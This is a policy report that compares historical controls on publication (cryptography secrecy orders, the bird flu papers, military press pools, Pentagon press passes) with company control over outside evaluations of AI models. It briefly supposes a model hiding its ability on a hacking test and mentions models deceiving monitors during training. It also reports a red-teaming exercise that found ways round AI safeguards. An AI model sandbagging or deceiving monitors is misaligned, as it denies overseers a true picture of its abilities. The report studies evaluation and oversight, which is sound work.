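|---|---|---|---|
| Davida's encryption device | Secrecy order | About two months | Yes, according to Inman |
| The Seattle voice scrambler | Secrecy order | Until October 1978 | No public finding |
| Six code-related inventions from the 1930s | Secrecy orders | More than 40 years, and still secret in 1980 | Unknown |
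| Part of a research grant to the computer scientist Leonard Adleman | National Science Foundation, after the NSA intervened | August to December 1980 | Not applicable, since he hadn't done the work |

Secrecy orders on outsiders were fairly rare. According to testimony in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), a House Committee on Government Operations hearing record, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979 and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings. The other 43 are a better measure of how often an order surprised an inventor.

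The pressure in the grant dispute was softer. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, told Adleman it wouldn't fund parts of his proposal, which the NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency might later classify his results. The foundation eventually gave him the grant, but required him to notify it of results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same condition in a grant to his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

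### Voluntary review and Davida's dissent

Inman wanted more power than these laws gave him. In 1978 he told the journal *Science* that he would like authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over atomic energy. In a speech quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, he said he worried that the government had "too little" power over outside researchers.

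The Justice Department had already concluded, in a May 1978 opinion for the White House, that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to ideas that private scientists had developed. It added that a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which wasn't made public until a congressional subcommittee published it in 1980. The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

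Inman also talked to academics, which worked better. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had sought the security clearance needed to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

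Under their plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly and, as far as possible, explain any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could publish even if the panel sided with the NSA.

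By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. According to Wallerstein, it thought that two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a large share of researchers were probably cooperating. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the hardest case, in which an author who expects the NSA to object to an important discovery could decide not to send the paper.

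The NSA too feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers that the journal's referees were already reading. It would presumably have preferred to see papers first, but an earlier review would have delayed every author to catch very few problems.

Davida, the group's only dissenter, opposed any restraint on the research and pointed out how hard it is to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The NSA did not get compulsory review of academic papers, so on that point he was too pessimistic. But his suspicion was reasonable, because the agency had recently threatened him with prison over material that was already public. The secrecy orders also continued. Landau's *Zero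 Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes a later one on work that three Israeli computer scientists had already presented at conferences.

Wallerstein warns against assuming the scheme would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen active researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Few papers caused a problem. Reviewing papers would be much harder in a field with thousands of researchers and no expert agency.

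The history of public-key cryptography also suggests that stopping the early papers would not have suppressed the ideas for long. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, secretly discovered the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. The American academics rediscovered them within a few years without knowing about GCHQ's work, which stayed secret until 1997.

### Bernstein and the export of source code

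The dispute over export rules returned in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. According to CyberLaw, he had described it in English, in equations and in source code, the text programmers write that a computer can turn into a working program. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995.

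The main question in the case was whether source code is speech. The government said it was controlling what the code could do, since anyone could run it to encrypt messages. Bernstein replied that programmers also use code to explain ideas to each other, often more precisely than they could in English. Both descriptions are accurate, which made the case difficult. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new rules the Commerce Department was using after it took over licensing from the State Department.

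The rules sometimes had absurd effects. An engineer at the telecoms company Qualcomm complained in U.S. Congress' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) that he could go to jail for exporting a floppy disk. The State Department held one of his company's licence applications for 42 days and returned it without a decision, and the Commerce Department then took another 42 days. Similar software was already easy to get abroad. But the rules could still delay American companies that wanted to build strong encryption into their products, and that delay may have mattered more to the NSA than stopping Bernstein's paper.

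A federal appeals court upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in May 1999, but then withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. As with Morland's article, the government changed its position before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. Bernstein's case ended in 2003.

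### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams raised the problem that the Federation of American Scientists had predicted in 1979. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

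The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed the recommendation on as a nonbinding request, and both journals held the papers while they considered it.

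The board's argument resembled Warren's. A flu pandemic could kill millions and nobody could undo it, and readers could understand the warning without a recipe. The strongest objection was that some readers needed the details. Health workers in countries with infected poultry could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and other laboratories could test vaccines and drugs against them. *Science* therefore said that its decision would depend heavily on whether the government had a clear plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

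No one found a workable plan. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries could receive the details, and then trust all of them to keep the details safe. American law offered little between open publication and formal classification. Export rules exempted published research but could apply to details sent abroad privately. Someone might also have requested the government's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. It favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, to allow time to review laboratory safety and explain the work to the public.

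The US board reconsidered revised versions of both papers at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, and the board had heard more evidence that knowing the mutations would help with surveillance. The government had also just adopted a policy for reviewing risky experiments before researchers had results to publish. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a vote for publication, which the officials denied.

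Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the final manuscript abroad as an export. He applied under protest and received a licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request had held back Kawaoka's methods for about four and a half months and Fouchier's for about six.

Nobody outside the two teams published the missing methods during that time, so independent discovery did not defeat this restriction as it had defeated the injunction against *The Progressive*. It would probably have become a problem eventually, because two laboratories had reached similar results by different routes at about the same time, which suggests that other skilled teams could have done so too. Some of the information had also spread before the board asked for any removals. Fouchier had described his findings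 at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the journals' referees had read the full papers.

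## Reporters under military rules, from the Gulf War to the Pentagon's 2025 credentials

Restrictions on the hydrogen bomb article, cryptography and bird flu applied to people who already had the information. Armed forces can restrict information earlier, by deciding where reporters go and whom they meet. In Vietnam, accredited reporters could travel widely and publish without review if they followed some ground rules, and many officers later blamed press coverage for the loss of public support for the war. The US military has since tried three different systems: escorted pools in the 1991 Gulf War, embedding in Iraq in 2003, and conditions on Pentagon press passes since 2025.

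### Press pools in the Gulf War

In August 1990, as American troops began moving to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an officer drafting a press plan wrote that reporters "will be escorted at all times. Repeat, at all times" (Who Built America?, *New Media Policies Reported in New York Times*).

A press pool is a small group of reporters who visit a place on behalf of other reporters and share what they produce. The military had a practical reason to use pools, since more than a thousand journalists had come to Saudi Arabia and a combat unit can carry only a few. But the rules made pools almost the only permitted way to reach the fighting. Under the *Guidelines For News Media*, the military would keep all other reporters out of forward areas.

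An escort took the pool to a unit and usually stayed during interviews. A public affairs officer in the field then checked the copy for details such as troop numbers and future operations. If the officer and the reporter disagreed, the dispute went to the military's press office in Dhahran and then to the Pentagon. The reporter's own news organisation made the final decision, so PBS's *Reporting America at War* goes slightly too far when it describes this as approval by military censors.

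Few disputes reached Washington. Pete Williams, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that officials there reviewed five of more than 1,300 written pool reports and cleared four. His figures leave out any changes that reporters accepted in the field to avoid delaying their reports. In one well-known case, an officer changed a description of returning bomber pilots from "giddy" to "proud", a change that had nothing to do with security.

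Delays probably affected coverage more than deletions did. Copy from the desert often had to travel to Dhahran by road or air on transport the military controlled. According to Stars and Stripes (1991), news executives told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that review and slow transport had held up their stories and pictures once the ground war began. The ground war lasted about 100 hours, so a two-day delay was nearly half its length.

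The executives had complained to Cheney in April 1991 that "Pools did not work", in a letter quoted by Grenada National Archives (1996). A report they issued that summer described American troops threatening reporters and placing some under military arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

The military's security argument was fairly strong. Before the ground attack, the army moved two corps far to the west to go round the main Iraqi defences, and Iraqi commanders apparently didn't expect it. One careless report could have given the plan away. According to a Marine Corps account on GulfLINK, a Defense Department website, the ground rules weren't much different from those at Normandy and Iwo Jima, and reporters objected far more to the review of their copy than to the rules.

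Cheney also had a reason that had little to do with security. In a 1995 interview quoted in American Journalism Review, he said he couldn't be confident that the press would tell his side of the story. This is a good argument for the televised briefings the Pentagon held throughout the war, but a poor one for keeping reporters away from soldiers.

In May 1992 the Pentagon and the main news organisations agreed on nine principles for covering future wars. Open and independent reporting would be the normal method, with pools mainly for remote places and the first stage of an operation. They couldn't agree on security review, so each side issued its own statement.

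### Embedding in Iraq

Reporters had much better access during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An embedded reporter lived and travelled with one military unit, often for weeks. Estimates of how many reporters were embedded at the start range from about 600 to 775, and some worked for foreign outlets.

Under the Pentagon's guidance of February 2003, reporters signed ground rules that listed what they could and couldn't publish. The guidance didn't require a general review of their copy. Reporters could give approximate troop strength and a unit's general location. They couldn't give exact numbers for smaller units, precise locations, future or cancelled operations, rules of engagement, or details of how the military gathered intelligence. They also had to withhold the names and recognisable images of American casualties until the family knew or 72 hours had passed.

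Commanders could delay a report, or temporarily stop all transmissions, if reporting might endanger an operation. They could also offer a reporter sensitive information in exchange for a security review of the resulting story. But the guidance said the rules were not meant to prevent the release of "derogatory, embarrassing, negative or uncomplimentary information", and it told officers to settle questions within minutes if possible.

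A reporter who broke the rules could lose their embed immediately. The liability waiver that reporters signed also let the government end an embed at any time and for any reason.

Some removals had an obvious security justification. Geraldo Rivera of Fox News, travelling with the 101st Airborne Division, had to leave after he drew a map in the sand on live television showing where the troops were and where they were going. The justification was more doubtful in 2008, when the Marines ended the embed of photographer Zoriah Miller after he published pictures of Marines killed in a suicide bombing. The Marines said the pictures showed the enemy how well the attack had worked, but the pictures also gave Americans a view of the war that they rarely saw.

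Pentagon officials wanted reporters close to the fighting partly because they expected Iraq to make false claims about American conduct, and a journalist's denial would be more convincing than a general's. They presumably also hoped that reporters who got to know soldiers would write favorably about them.

Embedding could also produce stories the military would not have chosen. On 31 March 2003, soldiers fired on a vehicle full of civilians at a checkpoint near Najaf. The military first said that the soldiers had fired warning shots and that seven people had died. William Branigin of the *Washington Post*, who was embedded with the unit, reported ten deaths and quoted a captain shouting at his men that they hadn't fired a warning shot soon enough. A pool reporter would probably have arrived later, with an escort, and heard only the official version.

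### What the content studies found

*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) compared articles from large US newspapers in the opening days of the Gulf War, the war in Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq. The researchers coded each article's tone towards the military and its personnel, and whether it described a single event (an "episodic" frame) or gave wider context. Articles by embedded reporters were more favourable to the military and to individual soldiers, and more episodic.

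In *Embedding the Truth*, Aday, Livingston and Hebert (2005) studied 1,820 television stories from ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox News and Al Jazeera. They measured the tone of each story and each channel's overall picture of the war. Most stories were neutral in tone on every channel except Fox News, but the American networks showed a lot of weaponry and very little blood or dissent. A viewer could have watched hours of accurate, neutral reports and still come away with a misleading idea of the invasion.

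The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *Embedded Reporters* (2003), a smaller study from the first week of the war, is consistent with this. It examined 108 television reports by embedded journalists and classified 94% as mainly factual. None of the 108 showed anyone being hit by a weapon.

Censorship under the ground rules explains only a little of these patterns. The rules covered things like locations and plans, and Branigin's story shows that a reporter could describe dead civilians and an officer's anger at his own men. Where the reporter is seems to matter more. A reporter in an armoured column sees the gun fire but often not the house it hits. The column then moves on, and the reporter can't stay behind to interview the family, because the rules didn't allow embedded journalists to bring their own vehicles. This would produce episodic stories with few Iraqis in them even if the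 reporter felt nothing for the soldiers.

Dependence and sympathy are harder to tell apart. Embedded reporters relied on their units for food, transport and protection from attack. They may have criticized the soldiers less because they feared losing their place, or because they had come to like them. Comparing embedded articles with other articles can't show which, but following the same reporters' work after they left could. If they became more critical once they no longer needed the unit, dependence was probably the main cause, because sympathy should last longer.

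Another weakness of the comparison is that embedded and non-embedded reporters covered different subjects. An article about a platoon rescuing a wounded man will sound warmer than one about strategy from Washington, whoever writes it. American networks had also long been reluctant to show dead bodies, so some of the bloodless coverage would probably have occurred without embedding.

### The Pentagon's press passes

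The dispute that began in 2025 concerns access to the Pentagon building. Reporters with passes had long had desks there and could walk the unclassified corridors without an escort. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restricted their movements. The Pentagon's *Department of Defense May 23 Memo* (2025) explains that he wanted to reduce opportunities for accidental or unauthorised in-person disclosures.

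The Pentagon went much further in September. Lee (2025), in *Pentagon tightens news media restrictions*, reported that journalists would have to pledge not to report information that officials hadn't authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. The Pentagon softened the requirement in October after news organisations objected. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new version didn't require journalists to submit articles for approval.

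But the October rules still let the Pentagon take away a pass for soliciting unapproved information. An advertisement or social media post that asked Pentagon staff to disclose non-public information without authorisation "would constitute a solicitation that could lead to revocation", according to the memo quoted in Axios' *What the new Pentagon media rules actually say* (2025). The Pentagon had a legitimate worry, because a leaked plan of attack can get people killed, but the rule covered much more than that. A reporter who asked staff whether a weapons programme was over budget could also have lost their pass.

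Reporters handed in their passes on 15 October. ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC all refused to sign, according to CBS News' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule*, and so did the Associated Press and the *New York Times*. The trade press also protested, arguing in a joint statement that the department itself benefited from having reporters in the building (Defense One, *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon*, 2025). By March 2026 the remaining press corps came mostly from conservative outlets that had accepted the policy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge weighs New York Times bid to block policy limiting journalists' access* (2026). The outlets that had refused kept reporting from outside.

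The *Times* and its reporter Julian Barnes sued the Department of Defense in December 2025. Most of the case history below comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* and the D.C. Circuit's *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could reporters walk the building alone? |
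|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Judge Paul Friedman struck down parts of the policy | Yes, in principle |
| 23 March | The Pentagon issued a revised policy and closed the press area | No |
| 9 April | Friedman ruled that the revision broke his order | Briefly at issue; he paused this part on 13 April |
| 27 April | The appeals court suspended his ruling on escorts | No |
| 30 June | In a second lawsuit, Friedman blocked the escort rule as retaliation | Yes, in principle |
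| 16 July | The appeals court suspended that decision too | No |
| 16 November | The appeals court heard argument | No |

Friedman gave two main reasons in March. The policy was too vague for reporters to know what would make them lose their passes, and officials had used it to exclude journalists whose views they disliked.

The revised policy replaced "solicitation" with "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure". The Pentagon's *Implementation of Revised Media In-Brief* (2026) defined this as asking a particular employee for classified or otherwise controlled information while knowing the employee wasn't allowed to give it. General appeals for tips were now permitted. But if a reporter offered an employee anonymity in exchange for information, the Pentagon would presume the reporter knew the disclosure was unauthorized, and the reporter would have to prove otherwise. Since sources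 often want anonymity simply to protect their careers, this could have applied to a lot of ordinary reporting. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Friedman blocked the clause in April. The Pentagon's emergency appeal concerned only the escorts.

The Pentagon argued that it could no longer let reporters walk around without escorts because Friedman had struck down its means of screening them for security risks. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, also claimed a "meaningful reduction" in unauthorised disclosures under the new policy. That may be true, but his statement gave no figures, and the Pentagon was hunting for leakers at the same time. Escorts also cannot stop officials from disclosing information by phone. In March 2025 the president's national security adviser accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat about air strikes on Yemen.

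In July the appeals court split two to one over whether a rule that applies to every reporter can count as retaliation against one newspaper. The majority thought the government would probably win, because the *Times* hadn't shown that escorts harmed it more than anyone else. Judge Bradley Garcia, who had voted for the April suspension, dissented. He argued that if the threat of an escort would deter one journalist from speaking, threatening all of them would hardly remove the effect. Neither side had a precedent that settled the question, but Garcia's reasoning seems better, since otherwise an official could lawfully punish a critic by punishing everyone.

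Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'* that at the November hearing one judge told the department it had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing". The escort rule remained in force while the court considered the appeal.

Researchers have less evidence about how the policy has changed coverage than about how embedding did. Friedman relied on statements from reporters and former officials, and concluded that escorts made informal conversations difficult or impossible. This is plausible, because pool reporters made the same complaint in 1991. A colonel might tell a reporter in a corridor that an official account is wrong, but is unlikely to do so with a press officer listening. Many outlets had left the building, however, so a study would have to separate the effect of escorts from the effect of having no pass.

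### What unembedded reporters found

Independent reporters could cover places and people that military units never took journalists to see. During the Gulf War, Peter Arnett of CNN stayed in Baghdad and reported on the bombing, including a strike on a shelter that killed hundreds of civilians. One congressman called him the Joseph Goebbels of Saddam Hussein's regime, according to American Foreign Relations' *Television The Persian Gulf War*. Arnett avoided the American military's restrictions but worked under Iraqi censors. His reports were still valuable because no American press pool could have seen the damage in Baghdad.

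Some stories came out only after the fighting ended. In September 1991 Patrick Sloyan of *Newsday* revealed that American forces had used ploughs mounted on tanks to bury Iraqi soldiers in their trenches, some of them alive. No pool reporter had witnessed it. Sloyan based his story on interviews with soldiers who had taken part.

In *Among the Troops*, Lindner (2009) compared 742 articles by 156 print reporters from the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq War. Embedded reporters focused on soldiers' experiences, while those based in Baghdad wrote much more about civilians and how the war harmed them. The coverage by reporters who travelled independently fell in between.

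After the invasion, Associated Press journalists visited 60 of Iraq's 124 hospitals and counted at least 3,240 civilian deaths in a month of war. The true total was certainly higher, because the count left out the other 64 hospitals and anyone who died without reaching a hospital. An embedded reporter would have had to leave the unit to do this count.

Independent reporting could also correct the military's account of a single event. In November 2005 the Marines announced that a roadside bomb in Haditha had killed one Marine and 15 Iraqi civilians. An Iraqi journalism student filmed the bodies and the houses, and in March 2006 *Time* magazine used his video and interviews with survivors to challenge the announcement. Investigators later established that Marines had killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children in their homes.

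## Which historical controls have counterparts in AI and which do not

Whether a historical control has a working counterpart in AI depends mostly on who holds the source of the information, what happens to someone who breaks the rule, and whether an outsider could learn the same thing another way. The Marines' account of the Haditha killings collapsed partly because an Iraqi student could film the bodies and the houses. A company's account of an unreleased AI model is harder to challenge, since almost everything outsiders would want to examine is on the company's servers.

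People who work on AI evaluation have mostly compared it with other kinds of inspection. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared it with bank supervision, and Casper and colleagues pointed to nuclear inspectors and financial auditors. The pairings in the table are this report's own inferences from the historical cases.

| Historical control | Nearest AI counterpart | Who holds the source | What enforces the rule | Another way to learn it | Does it carry over? |
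|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press pools and Pentagon passes | Developers choose their evaluators | The military; the developer | Exclusion | Reporters could interview soldiers later; evaluators can test a model after release | Yes |
| Escorts | Staff who watch evaluators; company laptops | The military; the developer | Loss of access | Sources may talk elsewhere | Yes |
| Security review of copy | Rights to approve or redact reports | The military; the developer | Loss of access, and for AI a contract claim | Other witnesses; few for an unreleased model | Yes, often in a stronger form |
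| Restraint to keep access | Evaluators drop or soften claims | The military; the developer | No further invitation | Rival reporters; few rival evaluators | Yes |
| Official summaries such as the Smyth Report | System cards and risk reports | The government; the developer | Criminal law; confidentiality terms | Physicists could rediscover much of it; outsiders can't rediscover internal records | Yes |
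| Approved sources | Lists of approved staff; attestation | Officials; employees | Lost press passes; dismissal | Leaks and whistleblowers | Yes |
| "Born secret" | None for private AI research | Anyone who works it out | Injunction or prosecution | Independent discovery | No |
| Wartime consensus among editors | Agreements about a few dangerous details | Editors; researchers and reporters | Mostly reputation | Often | Only for narrow subjects |
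| An expected end to secrecy | Few fixed dates | The government; the developer | An order; a contract | Sometimes | Mostly no |
| One state's monopoly | Rival companies and released models | One government; several firms | Criminal law; each firm's contracts | Yes for released models, rarely for internal ones | Only for internal models |
| Constitutional limits on the censor | None on most private contracts | The government; the developer | Courts | Not applicable | No |

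The controls in the first six rows depend on possession. Whoever has what outsiders want to see can refuse to show it without a special law. These controls transfer well to AI when a company has the only copy, outsiders hope to be invited back, and nobody else has a legal right to look. The controls in the other rows depended on a statute, a war, a national monopoly or a court, and companies have no close substitute for these.

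Whether a historical control has a counterpart in AI can therefore change for the same model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who tests it and most of its influence over what testers say, but keeps the training records. The EU's AI Act weakens the control that comes from possessing a model in a different way, by letting the European Commission choose the experts and compel access.

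### Entry, escorts and review

Only some reporters got places in the Gulf War press pools, but they had to share their reports with newspapers without a place. AI developers also give access only to outside evaluators they choose, but they generally don't require them to share their results with other evaluators. METR, for example, has no general duty to give its raw results to evaluators Anthropic didn't choose.

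An AI version of the pool rule could require METR to share its results with, for example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute under the same confidentiality terms. It would then matter less that companies choose their own evaluators, because others could check the work. A developer could object that more people would know its secrets. That objection is fair for Anthropic's analysis of research bottlenecks, but weaker for ordinary test results.

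Escorts may also be more effective in AI than they were in the Gulf War. Reuters reported that the parties to the autumn negotiations discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they worked (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried in The Indian Express). A Gulf War escort could listen to an interview but couldn't easily tell which other questions the reporter was considering. A company that supplies an evaluator's laptop could probably record every file the evaluator opens. It would then know what the evaluator suspected, and could prepare an answer or, at worst, hide evidence.

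The EU's implementing regulation addresses this problem by letting the Commission tell a company to switch off such logs. A private evaluator would have to negotiate for the same protection.

Company review can give the reviewer more power than military censorship, though it looks milder. Editors under the wartime press code, news organisations in the Gulf War and authors in the NSA's voluntary scheme made the final decision about publication. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic had the final decision on any non-public evidence. On this point, the assessment more closely resembles the compulsory censorship of combat reporters and of the press in occupied Japan.

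The difference is probably because an editor in 1943 often had the story already, so the censors had little to offer in exchange, whereas METR got its evidence from Anthropic partly in exchange for giving the company the right to redact. The Gulf War rules probably did more harm by delaying reports than by deleting material from them, but METR published within a week of finishing its work at Anthropic.

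### Restraint, summaries and approved sources

Studies of embedded reporters couldn't separate the effects of dependence on the military from those of sympathy with the soldiers. There is some direct testimony from AI evaluators, however. The METR and Redwood investigators admitted that their wish not to deter companies had affected their drafting.

The spring pilot shows how this can happen without anyone suppressing a major finding. METR says that some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were cut from the public report, and that it didn't flag the cuts because it didn't think they were important enough to its conclusions. Just as a series of accurate television reports could show a war with hardly any blood, a report can lose much of its force through decisions that may each have been reasonable.

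METR has criticised the companies despite depending on them. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It thought a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research earlier than the report assumed.

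Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year, so the penalty for candour may be lighter than evaluators fear, at least for METR, which Anthropic would find hard to replace. A new evaluator with no reputation could be less confident of this.

Evaluators also control information among their own staff. METR (2026) sorts sensitive matters, including model access, relations with companies and its own funding, into six levels that run from public to internally siloed. Secret weapons programmes similarly limit what each person knows. An evaluator's internal limits should make companies more willing to share information with it, but they can also leave fewer colleagues able to check a finding that outsiders can't check either.

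The Smyth Report explained the atomic bomb mostly through the physics that was safe to release, and led some readers to overestimate what physicists had contributed. Test scores could have a similar effect in AI. thezvi points out that METR's public case for acceleration centres on scores and other estimates, and reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case it can't show. If so, outsiders may spend their time arguing about whether the scores measure real progress, even though METR's view also depends on much that they can't see.

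A summary with no redactions can also be hard to check. In its updated review of the February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A rule requiring companies to mark every redaction would not have covered that evidence.

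OpenAI's attestation rule for staff remarks resembles the wartime code's exception for facts released by an "appropriate authority". In both, a fact becomes publishable once someone responsible vouches for it. But the wartime government had many authorities who didn't always coordinate, which is how a general in Tennessee nearly revealed the purpose of Oak Ridge. OpenAI can coordinate its answers much more easily. An OpenAI employee who bypasses the approved channel may lose a job, a heavier penalty than a reporter's loss of a Pentagon press pass.

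### Secrecy from the moment of discovery

No American law makes private AI research secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Even the June export order left people free to publish what they knew about the two models. A student who independently worked out a training method that Anthropic was protecting as a trade secret could normally publish it.

This freedom is more limited than it seems. Howard Morland could piece together how the hydrogen bomb works from public sources because physics is the same everywhere, but nobody can derive from published science how often a particular model deceived its monitors during training.

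General methods probably won't stay secret for long, because others will discover them independently, as happened with public-key cryptography. Outsiders can't independently discover facts about one company's internal model, because the company controls the only place where those facts can be found. The company therefore doesn't need anything like the Atomic Energy Act to keep them secret.

### Consensus and end dates

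Most American editors and the officials who asked them for silence wanted the same side to win the war. AI reporters have no comparable shared purpose. The Information evidently saw no duty to keep quiet about the design of OpenAI's Astra, and many of its readers would think that reporting it was the publication's job.

Narrow agreements can still work. Security researchers often keep a flaw confidential until the company has had time to fix it, and most reporters would probably agree not to print working instructions for a biological weapon. These agreements resemble the better wartime requests because they concern a specific fact and an obvious danger. Editors would have little reason to accept a request to keep quiet about everything that might help a competitor, since it involves neither.

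The wartime code also had a natural end. Officials and editors expected most wartime restrictions to be temporary, and the Office of Censorship closed the day after Japan's surrender was announced. Government secrecy can last much longer, as with the decades-old secrecy orders on cryptographic inventions.

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly don't appear to include a date for releasing what they redact. Setting one would probably do the companies little harm, because commercial secrets about AI lose value quickly. Details of how Anthropic sped up its research in October 2026 may be of little use to a competitor two years later. A contract could require redacted material to be released after two years unless the company gave a new reason to withhold it. The main exception would be information that stays dangerous, such as a method for making a pathogen.

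### Rival firms and released models

In 1945 one government controlled the atomic bomb programme's secrets. Outsiders can study AI much more easily, at least once a company has released a model, which is why METR could test DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' help.

A US government exercise in October 2024 shows why withholding results is less effective when the model is public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Virginia. About 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards.

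NIST never published the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing Wired, reports that several people familiar with the matter said the results were withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee compared the case to earlier political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST declined to comment, so its reasons remain uncertain. The government withheld its own report, which is secrecy rather than censorship, unless it also stopped the participants from describing their findings.

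The secrecy also had limited effect on at least one discovery. Meta's Llama would discuss how to join terrorist groups when asked in certain languages, including Marathi and Telugu. Llama's weights are public, so anyone who suspected a weakness in other languages could have tested for it. The other targets included commercial systems, which would have been harder to investigate without cooperation.

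Competition between developers doesn't solve the problem of internal models. A company might want to expose a rival's dangerous model, but it usually can't see the model before release.

Even so, outsiders could have come fairly close to METR's headline figure. About six weeks earlier, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. METR's access therefore changed the estimate only modestly. It was more useful for investigating what was causing the acceleration, which can't be determined from the published scores alone. But all three figures come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

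### Courts and contracts

American judges made the government give reasons in the *Progressive* case and in the dispute over Pentagon press passes. An evaluator who objects to a redaction has no similar way to make a company justify it to the public. If a dispute over a redaction reached court, the judge would mainly consider what the evaluator and the company had agreed, and the report's readers are not a party to that agreement. Some experts told Reuters that without common standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

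Unlike the government's rules on atomic secrets, private contracts generally bind only the people who sign them. A reporter who receives a leaked draft of an evaluator's work may well be free to publish it, although the person who leaked it could be in serious trouble.

Cases where a government influences a private company are harder. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials can't coerce a private party into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. But the reported White House request that American testing come before Britain's concerned access rather than speech, and a company might comply willingly. A foreign evaluator would struggle to show that this was government censorship, even if it left the evaluator with nothing to publish.

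### Evidence that may exist nowhere else

Reporters mostly find out what other people already know. When Patrick Sloyan revealed that American forces had buried Iraqi soldiers in their trenches, the men who did it had known for months. Keeping reporters away delayed the story, but any of those men could still tell it.

An evaluator often has to create the evidence. Suppose a model scores low on a hacking test because it is hiding its ability. The developer may not know this until someone retrains the model and sees the score rise. If the developer refuses to allow the retraining, there will be no result for an employee to leak.

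This makes control over entry more serious for evaluators than for most reporters. Evaluators' mistakes are also harder to catch, because anyone checking their work needs the same model, and probably the same tools and settings, while a second reporter can call the same witnesses as the first. In the Hugging Face inquiry, even the first investigators couldn't query the main model.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's innovation department (ISED), acknowledges part of this difficulty and says evaluators should disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other evaluators to replicate it where feasible. Both are harder when a conclusion is published without its method.

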